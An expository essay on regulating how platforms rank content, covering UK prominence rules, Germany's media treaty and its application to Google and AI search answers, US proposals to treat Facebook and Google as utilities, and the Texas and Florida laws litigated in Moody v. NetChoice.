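A public broadcaster also needs people to find it. British law has long required programme guides to list the main public service channels near the top, but viewers now often start from the home screen of a smart television, where the manufacturer decides which apps appear first. The Media Act 2024 extends the older rule to television interfaces that ministers designate because many people use them. These interfaces must carry iPlayer and the other public service broadcasters' apps that Ofcom designates, and give them "appropriate prominence". Broadcasters and manufacturers negotiate the terms, and Ofcom can settle disputes.

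The Act has a similar rule for smart speakers. If a listener asks a designated voice assistant for a British radio station, the assistant must play that station, and its operator may not charge the station for this or insert its own advertisements. This is already a must-carry duty for an assistant, but it is easy to follow because the listener has named a station. If someone asks what happened in Parliament today, the rule does not help a regulator decide which source the assistant should use.

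Neither rule covers the order of videos on YouTube. In July 2025 Ofcom recommended that YouTube make public service programmes prominent, on fair commercial terms, and that the government consider legislation. A rule like that has to name the favoured broadcasters. Google (2019) objected, in comments on a German draft treaty, that making some content easier to find always disadvantages other content, including content unrelated to the media. This is true, and supporters of prominence rules would say that it is the purpose. Such rules therefore differ from a duty to treat everyone alike.

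### The German media treaty

Germany's sixteen states, rather than the federal government, are responsible for broadcasting, and they agree common rules by treaty. On 7 November 2020 the Interstate Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*) replaced their old broadcasting treaty. It covers a new category, media intermediaries, which gather other people's journalistic content, select from it and present it to users. These include search engines and social networks. Intermediaries with fewer than a million users a month in Germany are exempt, as are those that specialise in goods or services.

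Section 93 requires an intermediary to publish the criteria that decide whether content gets onto the service and stays there. It must also explain the central criteria by which it gathers, selects and presents content, how much weight they have, and how its algorithms work. The explanation must be easy to find and understand. In his slides *Regulierung von Medienintermediären*, Thomas Fuchs, then head of the media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, identified trade secrets as a complication in disclosing the weights and algorithms. He also listed criteria that Facebook had named, such as the pages a user follows, the type of content, the user's phone model, the connection speed and the probability of an interaction.

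A list like this contains no numbers, so the company in the earlier quiz example could raise the weight on shares tenfold without changing the list. The duty to explain weights should fill that gap, but only if regulators require descriptions more precise than "important".

Section 94 forbids an intermediary from discriminating against journalistic content if the intermediary has a particularly strong influence on whether people see that content. The first part of the ban forbids it from systematically departing from its own published criteria, for or against a particular provider, without an objective reason. The second forbids criteria that systematically and unfairly hinder providers. A search engine that says it ranks news by freshness but always places one newspaper's stories below older ones, without an objective reason, would breach the first part. A search engine that openly reserved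 the top position for a single source would be following its criteria, but the criteria could breach the second part.

Section 93 therefore supports section 94, much as AT&T's filed schedules let customers check what they were charged. A vague disclosure weakens the first part of the ban, because vague criteria are hard to depart from. The second part requires a regulator to decide what is unfair. The authorities normally act only when a provider harmed by the discrimination complains, but they can act on their own if the breach is obvious.

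### Google and the health ministry's portal

The first case began almost immediately, on 10 November 2020, when Google and the federal health ministry announced that Google would show information from the ministry's new portal, gesund.bund.de, in prominent boxes on its results pages. A search for "migraine", for example, brought up the ministry's text with a link to the portal. Fuchs quotes the health minister, Jens Spahn, as saying that sound information was of no use to him if it ranked 783,000th on Google. SISTRIX's *Court prohibits cooperation between Google and Federal Ministry of Health*, an analysis by a search-marketing firm, counted 2,184 search terms that triggered the boxes and together accounted for 24 million searches a month.

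Publishers of health websites depend on visitors from searches like these. The deal also raised a constitutional concern because the government was arranging prominence for its own publication. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, examined the deal under press freedom, competition law and the new treaty. On 17 December 2020, the Hamburg/Schleswig-Holstein media authority opened proceedings against Google Ireland (Etteldorf, 2021, *State media authority initiates proceedings against Google*).

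NetDoktor, a health portal owned by the publisher Hubert Burda Media, got a faster result under antitrust law by asking the Munich Regional Court for an emergency order. According to *Cooperation between Federal Ministry of Health and Google stopped*, published by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented NetDoktor, the court found it proven that Google and the ministry had an agreement, and granted two motions. Under the judgment of 10 February 2021, LG München I (2021), Google faced a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It took the boxes down that day. The order applied to boxes that Google had reserved for the ministry by prior agreement. The court did not decide whether Google could have favoured the ministry's portal on its own initiative.

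The media regulators decided the case four months later through the ZAK, the state authorities' joint commission for nationwide services. ZAK's *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021) announced that the deal had unfairly hindered other providers of journalistic content and so breached section 94. The commission also upheld a complaint from the publisher of *Apotheken Umschau*, a health magazine that pharmacies give away. It issued a formal objection but no prohibition, because the antitrust ruling had already ended the deal.

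According to Fuchs's slides, the regulators assessed unfairness by weighing Google's legitimate interest in developing its search engine against other health publishers' need to earn money and the treaty's aim of protecting diversity. They also thought it relevant, at least indirectly, whether the state had exceeded the limits on its role as a source of information.

The regulators won the dispute over gesund.bund.de, but the case was unusually easy because the minister had announced the preference in public and anyone could see the box. Fuchs also asked whether outsiders could analyse and monitor complex ranking systems, how much information a regulator could demand, and how it could prove a breach in court. These questions mattered little in that dispute, but they would matter a great deal if a newspaper suspected that a feed had quietly moved its articles down.

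On the same day, the ZAK rejected four complaints about Google News Showcase, a news product that displays articles from participating publishers. Four regional publishers feared that Google would build Showcase into search and favour the participants. The ZAK answered that they had not actively tried to join and that Google had no duty to invite them. It also considered Showcase closer to a media platform than to an intermediary, and a different part of the treaty applies to media platforms. Publishers may therefore need a different legal claim for each Google product that displays their work, even when they object to the same kind of favouritism.

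### Objections to the ban and to national rules

Google objected to the discrimination ban in 2018, when the states were still drafting it. It argued that a search engine has to treat content unequally to work, and that nobody had a usable measure of discrimination. The first argument has little force against section 94, which allows unequal treatment and forbids unfair hindrance. The second is stronger, because the treaty does not define unfairness and the case-by-case weighing in the gesund.bund.de proceedings gives a company only a rough idea of what it may do.

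Google also argued that the ban conflicted with the EU's country-of-origin principle. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online service is regulated mainly by the member state where it is established, which for Google, Meta and several other large companies is Ireland. If each of the EU's 27 member states could add its own ranking rules, a company might have to run a different feed in each.

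Courts have since given this objection more support. In March 2022 the Cologne Administrative Court found that reporting duties in another German law, the Network Enforcement Act, breached EU law and could not apply to Google and Meta (Etteldorf, *Cologne Administrative Court*, 2022). On 9 November 2023, in a case about an Austrian platform law, the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that a member state may not impose general and abstract duties on a communication platform established in another member state (EuGH, *Bekämpfung rechtswidriger Inhalte im Internet*, 2023, the court's own announcement).

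A state can still act against a particular service, under conditions set out by Siems and Niehaus (2025). The service must pose a serious risk to an interest such as public order or health, and the measure must be necessary. The state must first ask the home country to act and wait to see whether it does enough. It must then notify the European Commission, which can ask it to withdraw the measure. Fuchs describes how his authority used this procedure to have two pornographic Twitter profiles blocked. It reported them to the company in late 2019, consulted the Commission and the Irish regulator in early 2020, held a hearing, issued orders in the third quarter and got the profiles blocked in Germany in the fourth. Because the process took about a year, a regulator would struggle to use it to supervise a ranking that changes every week.

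Germany's defence is that media pluralism is different. *Zum Gestaltungsspielraum der EU Mitgliedstaaten bei Einschränkungen der Dienstleistungsfreiheit* (2020), a study on the website of the Institute of European Media Law, argues that only a member state or its regions can judge what media diversity requires there, and that the subject is therefore at the core of national regulation and outside what the EU itself regulates. The E-Commerce Directive gives this some support, because it leaves room for national measures that defend pluralism, provided they respect EU law. The Austrian law dealt with illegal content, so a court could distinguish it from section 94. But section 94 is entirely general and abstract, and the 2023 judgment makes it much more vulnerable to legal challenge than it was when the states signed the treaty.

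### AI answers under the treaty

In January 2026, as heise online's *AI Overviews* reported, regional authorities, including the one for Berlin-Brandenburg, opened proceedings over the AI search service Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews containing false claims that a company lured customers into subscription traps and billed them after telephone calls that never took place (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. In 2013, Germany's highest civil court had required Google to check autocomplete suggestions only after someone complained, but the Munich court declined to extend that more lenient rule to AI Overviews.

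The ZAK issued its decisions on 14 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026), which gives that date for the Google case. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* describes the decisions as the first to apply the treaty to AI search engines and chatbots. The regulators classified the answers as the companies' own content, so the answers fall outside the part of the Digital Services Act that protects services from liability for what their users post. They also treated the services as intermediaries, because those services select and place links to other people's work.

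They accused Google of breaking both the transparency rules and the ban on discrimination, because it puts its own text at the top and pushes links to journalism down the page. Perplexity faced narrower complaints, about missing disclosures and the lack of a representative in Germany. The decisions took effect immediately, and both companies had a month to appeal. Google said that it would appeal and that AI Overviews had improved search in Germany, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *德國判 Google AI 概覽屬自有內容 歐盟恐改寫其 600 億美元搜尋業務*.

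The discrimination finding goes well beyond the gesund.bund.de case, in which Google had favoured one outside source over others and removing the box solved the problem. Now Google favours an answer that it composes from many sources. The Decoder points out that moving the links higher may not help publishers much, because studies show that people rarely click on a source once they have an answer. Google disputes those studies but has not released figures of its own.

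In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion commissioned by the media authorities, Oster and Busch (2026) agree with the regulators that an answer is normally the service's own content, because the service rewrites what it finds. They think that sections 93 and 94 apply to the accompanying links but mostly not to the answer. On this view, the company is legally responsible for its answer but owes fewer duties of care over how it composes the answer than over the links next to it.

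Their example is an AI search engine that invents information shortly before a federal election. The operator is responsible for the text, but German law has no general rule that published statements must be true, and the usual offences and claims cover only special cases such as defamation. The stricter duty of care for journalism does not apply either, because no human editor checks the answers. The two professors think that disclosure and non-discrimination duties could help expose or prevent such errors. It is easier to see how disclosure would help than non-discrimination, since a model can treat all its sources fairly and still invent something.

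Oster and Busch recommend a separate legal category for AI search engines. Operators would have to name and link their sources, explain how they select and rank them, avoid discriminating against journalism, and make especially trustworthy providers easy to find. The last two duties could conflict, much as prominence rules conflict with equal treatment, and someone would have to decide which providers deserve trust. Oster and Busch also expect a possible conflict with the European Commission, which may consider these services covered by the Digital Services Act.

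The states have not yet adopted such a category. In October 2025 they agreed key points for a new digital media treaty in two parts (Meese, *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*, 2025). The amendment that reached Berlin's parliament in August 2026 deals mainly with supervision under EU laws and with the regulators' own use of AI (Senat von Berlin, *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, 2026). taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported on 17 September that the states wanted a further treaty to regulate providers of AI-based information systems.

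## Proposals to regulate Facebook and Google as utilities

Germany's treaty mainly protects journalism from unfair ranking. In 2020, the year it took effect, two pairs of US-based writers proposed much broader rules for Facebook and Google. Josh Simons and Dipayan Ghosh wanted public oversight of how the companies rank what people see. The law professors K. Sabeel Rahman and Zephyr Teachout wanted to ban targeted advertising on services they considered essential, in order to change how the companies make money.

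### Earlier proposals

The idea began with search engines. In *Federal Search Commission*, Pasquale and Bracha (2007) asked whether the law should treat search engines like cable networks or phone books, and argued for some limits on how an engine may manipulate its results. They thought the First Amendment, properly understood, allowed this. The *Cornell Law Review* published the final version (Bracha and Pasquale, 2008).

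The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* (2007) that Pasquale and Bracha had concentrated on engines that deliberately suppress a particular website by hand. Such cases are the easiest kind of bias to condemn, and they are little help in judging a change to the ranking formula that moves thousands of sites at once. In an essay in the 2011 collection *The Next Digital Decade*, Geoffrey Manne saw the proposed commission as a bureaucracy for forcing companies to share what they had built.

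A decade later, Rahman's *The New Utilities* (2018) extended the argument to any private company that controls an "infrastructural" good, meaning one on which much of social and economic life depends. His examples ranged from the largest banks to Google, Amazon and Uber. He proposed three tools: firewalls between parts of a business, public obligations, and public options, which are publicly provided alternatives. His *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018) then distinguished three kinds of power that internet platforms hold: transmission, gatekeeping and scoring. The 2020 proposals are mostly about gatekeeping, since a feed or a search engine determines which of many available items a person is likely to notice.

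### Ranking as infrastructure

Simons and Ghosh begin with how many people depend on Facebook and Google for news. They cite figures showing that half of Americans got news from Facebook, and that Google's search results supplied just over half of the visits that news websites received from elsewhere, while Facebook supplied another 27%. They also repeat a claim that over 70% of internet traffic passes through sites the two companies own. This figure is much less reliable. As their notes acknowledge, it comes from a blogger's analysis of a single analytics firm's network, and critics have disputed it.

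Simons and Ghosh next argue that ranking involves political choices. In May 2020, President Trump posted about the protests in Minneapolis that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence, while Facebook took no action. Simons and Ghosh object that Facebook could make such a decision for its users without answering to anyone, and they would object even if Facebook had chosen well.

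None of this requires Facebook or Google to be a natural monopoly, and Simons and Ghosh take no firm position on whether they are. They think the concept of a utility has narrowed since the 1970s to focus on monopoly. In 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark included irrigation, flood prevention, radio and public health in his discussion of utilities. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* argues, by contrast, that even the broadest version of utility regulation never covered search or social media. But this is weak evidence against regulating them as utilities now, because neither existed in 1926.

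If a utility is any company with power over "the fundamental terms of citizens' common life", a large television network might qualify too. A legislature would need a narrower test, perhaps one limited to companies that rank other people's speech on a very large scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Pitfalls of Platform Analogies* grants that the comparison with common carriers has real merit, but recommends examining what is distinctive about platforms, such as their opaque algorithms, before fitting them into an old category.

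### Four obligations

Simons and Ghosh propose four obligations and think all of them would probably need a federal law. Simons disclosed that he was a visiting researcher on Facebook's Responsible AI team at the time.

**Public values.** The companies would have to follow rules on equal access, non-discrimination, safety and privacy. The main example of discrimination involves p(click), a model that predicts how likely a given user is to click on an advertisement. If women have tended to click on advertisements for lower-paid jobs, the model learns to show them more of those.

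Ranking can magnify a small difference. Suppose, to simplify, that a system knows only each user's sex and shows each user one of two job advertisements.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of clicking on the better-paid job | 2% | 3% |
| Probability of clicking on the worse-paid job | 3% | 2% |

A system that maximises clicks shows the better-paid job to every man and no women, so a gap of one percentage point in behaviour becomes a gap of 100 points in what people see. The next round of training data will also contain no women who clicked on the better-paid job, because none were shown it.

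With 100 women and 100 men, this system would get six clicks on average. Giving both groups equal exposure, by showing each advertisement to half of each group, would reduce that to five. Simons and Ghosh quote Senator Mark Warner's view that "a degree of computational inefficiency" is acceptable for the sake of fairness in jobs, credit and housing.

Real systems use many more signals, as well as advertisers' bids, but the problem also occurs in practice. In an experiment that Simons and Ghosh cite, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook in 2019 and gave them all the same target audience. Facebook showed the advertisements for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85% female.

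American law has since addressed part of this problem without classifying Facebook as a utility. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing discrimination case with the Justice Department. It agreed to build a system that makes the audience for a housing advertisement more similar, in sex and estimated race, to the pool of people eligible to see it. Compliance is fairly easy to test because both groups can be counted, whereas "equal access" for news stories has no comparable benchmark.

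Under targeted transparency, companies would have to disclose different information to citizens, regulators and researchers, according to their needs. Citizens would get a plain account of the principles behind the ranking and summary statistics about its results. Simons and Ghosh don't think the companies need to publish source code, because citizens care more about a system's effects than its workings. Regulators could ask for more, including the training data, the inputs and the outcomes that the models learn to predict. Researchers could get anonymised data after a regulator had vetted it.

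Giving the most sensitive material only to officials avoids much of the conflict over trade secrets. It also seems more useful than releasing code, since Twitter's 2023 code release was uninformative. But summary statistics can mislead if the company chooses them, so the public version is reliable only if regulators check the private one.

Companies would have to put a firewall between advertising and the management of public debate, much as newspapers separate their advertising departments from their newsrooms so that advertising staff can't tell reporters what to write. The comparison is incomplete because the people who rank posts at a social network may never speak to the advertising staff and still have instructions to keep users scrolling, which brings in advertising money.

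Simons and Ghosh consider **democratic governance** the most important of the four. They argue that people roughly agree on what a railway is for but disagree deeply about what a feed should promote. They therefore propose that companies convene citizen juries to help design high-stakes moderation systems and to consider questions such as political advertising. Companies might also hold monthly "mini-publics", which are recorded discussions on an agenda agreed between executives and regulators.

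The proposal leaves open whether a company would have to follow a jury's verdict. Executives could ignore inconvenient verdicts if they were only advisory. Binding verdicts would mean the government was forcing a company to rank speech as a jury had decided, which makes the constitutional problem much worse. Meta tried a voluntary version in 2022, consulting about 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality, but it kept the final decision for itself.

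### A ban on targeted advertising

Rahman and Teachout thought the advertising business itself was the problem. They proposed that essential infrastructure should not rely on surveillance or targeted advertising for its income. Their precedent is the utility regulator's power over prices, which also limits how a company may earn money from people who depend on it.

They ask readers to imagine public libraries that live on targeted advertising. Such a library would track every page its visitors turned. It would put the most inflammatory books at the front and try to keep people inside for as long as possible, and some readers would avoid pamphlets critical of the government because they knew someone was watching. Rahman and Teachout see the same incentives in Facebook, and list five features of a public sphere paid for in this way:

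- people have to accept surveillance to take part;
- companies profit from keeping them there as long as possible;
- ranking favours inflammatory material, because people share it;
- the company can change the rules at any time;
- each person sees something different, so the space only appears to be shared.

A ban would directly reduce the first of these, though a feed without targeted advertisements could still record clicks to rank posts. Its effect on the second and third depends on what replaces the lost income. Untargeted advertisements also earn more when people stay longer. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to keep people on the service, although a subscription company still wants customers to use it enough to renew. The ban would not address the last two, because fixing unstable rules would require something like the advance notice AT&T had to give, and personalised ranking can continue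 under any business model.

Some evidence links ranking to inflammatory material. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting users a newest-first feed. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes showed no detectable change after three months. Ranking therefore seems to hold attention and promote some incivility, but the experiment gives little support to the larger fear that ranking polarises people. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about a ban, because it changed the ranking and left the advertising in place.

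Rahman and Teachout expected companies to charge modest fees instead. They divided Facebook's annual revenue of about $55 billion by its 2.2 billion users and got $25 per person per year. But Facebook earned roughly $110 per user in the United States and Canada in 2018, so an American fee would have had to be about $9 a month to replace that revenue, and higher if many people refused to pay.

In November 2023 Meta offered EU users an ad-free version of Facebook and Instagram for €9.99 a month on the web. A year later it cut the price to €5.99, or about €72 a year. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because the original offer had made people choose between paying and accepting full tracking, with no equivalent version that used less personal data.

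### Can people do without them?

Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, made the fullest early case against regulating these platforms as utilities in *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* (2012). He was answering an earlier group of proposals, but most of his objections also apply to the 2020 ones.

Thierer argued that social networks lack the high fixed costs that make a water system hard to duplicate. A competitor needs code, computers and servers, and then has to attract users. His best example was MySpace. In 2007 a *Guardian* columnist asked whether it would ever lose its monopoly, but in 2011 Rupert Murdoch's company, which had paid $580 million for it in 2005, sold it for $35 million. Thierer also pointed out that people do not need social networks as they need water or electricity. He wrote that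 "life can go on without Facebook", and that anyone who disliked it could use LinkedIn, Google+, MySpace or Twitter.

Those four alternatives have proved rather weak evidence. Google+, which Thierer called a formidable threat to Facebook, closed to consumers in 2019. Google had ample code and servers, but it said 90% of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds. MySpace never recovered, Microsoft bought LinkedIn, and Twitter became X. Facebook passed three billion monthly users in 2023.

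Thierer had also predicted that if a platform shut out independent developers, developers and users would revolt and move elsewhere. In early 2023, Twitter banned independent apps for reading it and began charging for most access to its data. Many people tried competitors, but the company kept the policy. Meta reported that its app Threads, the largest new competitor, had 400 million monthly users by August 2025. Threads drew its first users from Meta's Instagram, so its growth hardly shows that a company without an existing social network could have done the same.

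TikTok is much better evidence for Thierer. It barely existed outside China in 2017 and had a billion users four years later. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, largely because Meta now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube. Search has changed less. Google's share of American searches grew from about 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, and in August 2024 another federal judge found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Thierer was writing about social networks, and his argument holds up better for them than it would for Google.

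European lawmakers reached a different conclusion about the same companies because they applied a different test. According to *EU Big Tech Laws* (de Streel, 2026), the Digital Markets Act covers types of service whose markets have "tipped" towards one or a few firms, and in which users and businesses are locked in and dependent. The Commission has designated services including Facebook, Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn. It has also designated TikTok, so a successful newcomer can be a gatekeeper. Microsoft's Bing met the size thresholds, but the Commission didn't designate it because too few people used it for businesses to depend on it.

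Simons and Ghosh also reply that their case never depended on Facebook being irreplaceable. If another company took its place, that company would have the same unaccountable control over public debate. This answers the MySpace example well, but it is a weaker reply if people can choose between several feeds with different rules, because no single company then controls the debate.

A more general weakness in Thierer's point about leaving is that people who quit Facebook still live among people who use it. If the feed ranks a notice about a school closure so low that fewer neighbours attend the meeting, and the school closes, those who quit Facebook lose the school too. Avoiding Facebook's effects on an election is likewise harder than quitting the service. But newspapers and television also affect people who don't use them, so this alone can't justify treating Facebook as a utility.

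### Entrenchment and control of speech

Thierer also warned that regulating a company as a utility tends to turn it into one. Regulators shelter the company from competition, and it may capture the regulators, as happened in part with AT&T. The 2020 proposals contain no entry licences or price caps, so they lack the most direct way of protecting an incumbent. Compliance costs could still favour large companies, although a law can exempt small ones.

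The proposals might entrench the companies in less obvious ways. A government that had built citizen juries into Facebook would have a reason to keep Facebook going. Rahman and Teachout say they would see value in some consolidation of key communications tools after a break-up. That is a concern for anyone who hopes a better network will replace Facebook.

Thierer predicted that limits on advertising could make companies charge for services that had been free. Rahman and Teachout wanted companies to charge users, because a company paid by its users has less reason to spy on them. The two sides largely agree about the effect on fees but disagree about whether free access is worth the surveillance. The answer probably depends on whether fees would force poorer users to leave.

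Thierer's last major objection is that rules on ranking would interfere with a company's editorial choices, an issue American courts have considered at length. Such rules also risk political control, regardless of American constitutional law. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to explain the basic principles of their systems, register influential ones with the internet regulator and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Simons and Ghosh might welcome each of these duties, but the same rules also direct companies to promote officially approved values.

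Thierer favoured telling users what data a company collects and letting them take it elsewhere, and he allowed that such policies might "perhaps even" be mandatory. He and supporters of utility regulation therefore have more common ground than the dispute over the word "utility" suggests. But disclosure about data collection would not show how a feed ranks the news, and users who move their photographs to another network still leave their friends behind.

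### Which duties have become law

Europe has enacted most of the proposed duties that have become law. De Streel concludes that the EU's two main platform laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, share several core features of utility regulation, although the EU did not design them as such.

| Proposed duty | Closest existing law | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment in ranking | Digital Markets Act; German media treaty | The EU bans gatekeepers from favouring their own services, and Germany protects journalism |
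| Explanation of ranking | EU Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019; Digital Services Act; German media treaty; China's 2022 rules | Companies must describe the main criteria but need not publish source code |
| Access for regulators and vetted researchers | Digital Services Act | The strongest duties apply only to very large services |
| Firewall between advertising and ranking | None | The Digital Markets Act limits combining personal data across services without consent |
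| Citizen juries | None | Companies have run voluntary consultations |
| Ban on targeted advertising | Digital Services Act | Platforms may not target minors by profiling them, or anyone by profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or health |

Lawmakers have mostly adopted the duties that leave the companies' business and management in place. Neither the EU nor the United States has enacted citizen juries or a general ban on targeted advertising, the two proposals that would most change how Facebook works. A bill to ban most targeted advertising was introduced in the U.S. Congress in January 2022 but never came to a vote. Texas and Florida had already passed laws with a different aim, to restrict what large social networks could remove or demote.

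## Texas, Florida and Ohio: common carrier rules in American courts

In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that President Trump had violated the First Amendment by blocking critics from his Twitter account. By the time the Supreme Court dealt with the case, *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* (2021), Trump had left office and Twitter had banned him, so the justices set the ruling aside as moot. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed, but wrote separately about what he saw as the larger problem, that Twitter could cut Trump off from 89 million followers without violating the First Amendment, which binds governments and not private companies.

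Thomas suggested that legislatures could limit a platform's right to exclude people. Common carriers and places of public accommodation, such as inns, have to accept all customers, and he saw a "fair argument" that some platforms were similar enough to either for the same rule to apply. Google had about 90% of the search market, and he did not think the existence of alternatives mattered much, comparing them to swimming across a river to avoid a toll bridge. He also noted that governments had often given carriers privileges in return for their duties, such as immunity from certain lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law of 1996, already gives platforms a similar privilege by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of what their users post.

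No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and it had no legal force. But Florida and Texas enacted laws along these lines within six months. Next TV's *Google to Court* reported that Ohio's attorney general quoted Thomas in a lawsuit against Google.

### What the Florida and Texas laws required

Florida's SB 7072 applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. The legislature found that such platforms should be treated similarly to common carriers. The law prohibited them from banning candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day, and exempted any company that owned a theme park, according to ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law*. Walt Disney World is in Florida, and legislators removed the exemption a year later, after falling out with Disney.

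Texas's HB 20 covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. Its central rule was that a platform could not "censor" users or posts because of their viewpoint. The law defined censoring to include "de-boosting" a post or denying it equal visibility, so the rule covered ranking as well as removal. The legislature declared the largest platforms common carriers and borrowed the phrase "affected with a public interest", the test from *Munn*.

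Under HB 20, a company could delete every post about a terrorist group, but it could not delete only the posts that praised the group. How the law applies to ranking is less clear. If users rarely click on or share posts that defend an unpopular opinion, a formula based on predicted clicks and shares will rank those posts lower, even if nobody at the company has considered the opinion. If Texas argued that this denied the posts equal visibility, the company could respond that it was giving users what they want.

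### Two appeals courts disagree

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade groups whose members include the large platforms, sued in Texas and Florida, and federal judges blocked the laws' main provisions before they took effect. In May 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit mostly agreed with the Florida judge. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that content moderation decisions were "protected exercises of editorial judgment", as quoted by FlaglerLive. He rejected the comparison with common carriers because the platforms had always made users accept their rules, and so had never offered to carry everything. He added that a legislature cannot remove a company's speech rights by calling it a common carrier.

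Florida barred platforms from restricting a "journalistic enterprise" because of its content, and defined the term partly by hours of video and number of viewers. Newsom also pointed out that Pornhub met this definition, so YouTube Kids could not have removed pornography that Pornhub posted there.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what the Eleventh Circuit decided about each provision:

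| Duty under SB 7072 | Eleventh Circuit, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Do not ban candidates | Likely unconstitutional |
| Do not use ranking algorithms on posts by or about candidates | Likely unconstitutional |
| Do not restrict journalistic enterprises because of their content | Likely unconstitutional |
| Apply the platform's own standards consistently | Likely unconstitutional |
| Let users opt out of algorithmic ranking | Likely unconstitutional |
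| Explain each removal or restriction to the user | Likely unconstitutional |
| Change the rules no more than once every 30 days | Likely unconstitutional |
| Publish the standards | Likely constitutional |
| Announce changes to the rules | Likely constitutional |
| Tell users how many people viewed their posts | Likely constitutional |

The Eleventh Circuit also let Florida require platforms to give banned users access to their own data for 60 days. It rejected every requirement that affected which posts people saw or in what order, including the opt-out, which would have let users, rather than the state, control ranking.

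Four months later the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law in full. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote the 2–1 decision, according to Media Coalition. He argued that a newspaper editor reads and chooses each article, while a platform publishes nearly everything without looking at it and removes a little afterwards. He compared platforms to a shopping centre that California had required to admit people collecting signatures, and to law schools that Congress had required to admit military recruiters. The Supreme Court had upheld both requirements because the hosts were not expressing anything by letting visitors in. Oldham also argued that companies that rely on Section 230 to avoid being treated as publishers cannot also claim a publisher's rights.

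The Section 230 argument is less persuasive than it sounds. A bookshop has a First Amendment right to choose its stock, but it is not automatically liable for every sentence in every book. Congress also passed Section 230 partly to encourage platforms to remove offensive material. But the argument may still weaken the platforms' protection from lawsuits. In August 2024 another federal appeals court ruled that if TikTok's recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not protect the company from being sued over them. That case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her.

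### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court decided both cases together on 1 July 2024 as *Moody v. NetChoice*. The majority's reasoning about feeds starts from *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 case. Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union, had run for the Florida legislature and wanted the *Herald* to print his replies to its editorials against him. The Court objected that a reply uses space and money that the paper could have spent on something else. It also said Florida's right-of-reply law would have failed even if printing the reply had cost nothing, because the law interfered with the work of editors. The second objection matters most for feeds, because they have almost unlimited room.

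Justice Elena Kagan applied this to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. She reasoned that a company that gathers other people's speech into a product of its own is expressing something, even if it leaves out only a little of what it receives. She also rejected the main justification for the Texas law, because a state may not change what a private speaker presents to achieve what the state considers a better balance of opinions. Four other justices joined all of this, and a fifth joined part of it.

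The justices nevertheless set aside both appeals court rulings, including the one that had favoured the platforms. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole. To win one on free speech grounds, a challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered only the main feeds. Nobody had worked out how the laws would affect direct messages, email or a service like Uber, and a rule against blocking private messages might well be constitutional.

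In a footnote to the majority opinion, Kagan also left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond "solely" to how users behave, without any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why this might matter. If a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, and a language model decides what is hateful, a human being with First Amendment rights may not have chosen anything.

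The majority did not discuss common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito complained about this in an opinion that Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, and he considered the majority's remarks about feeds nonbinding. So the Court has not formally rejected the carrier argument. But the argument seems unlikely to succeed for a curated feed, because a state would have to use the carrier label to do what Kagan said it may not do.

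### Texas and Florida after Moody

The Texas case returned to the Fifth Circuit, which in late 2024 sent it back to the district court to establish which activities the law covers, as Law360's *5th Circuit Remands For Lower Court Review Of Social Media Moderation Law* (2024) reported. NetChoice now has to document the burden on "each and every covered actor" and each of that actor's services, a requirement that AEI's *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough* criticises. The Fifth Circuit also told the district court to consider the Section 230 argument thoroughly, although the majority in *Moody* had not mentioned it. The case seems to have made little progress since.

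The Florida case has moved further. On 18 June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle refused to decide it without a trial, but he rejected Florida's main argument. The state had claimed that the First Amendment did not apply because algorithms choose posts to keep users on the service. Hinkle answered that people write the standards, build the algorithms that apply them and keep a great deal of content off the platforms. He read *Moody* as protecting a mixture of human and algorithmic curation as long as the company's judgments influence the feed. On this view, very few large feeds would fall into the gap Kagan's footnote left, because almost all of them remove some content.

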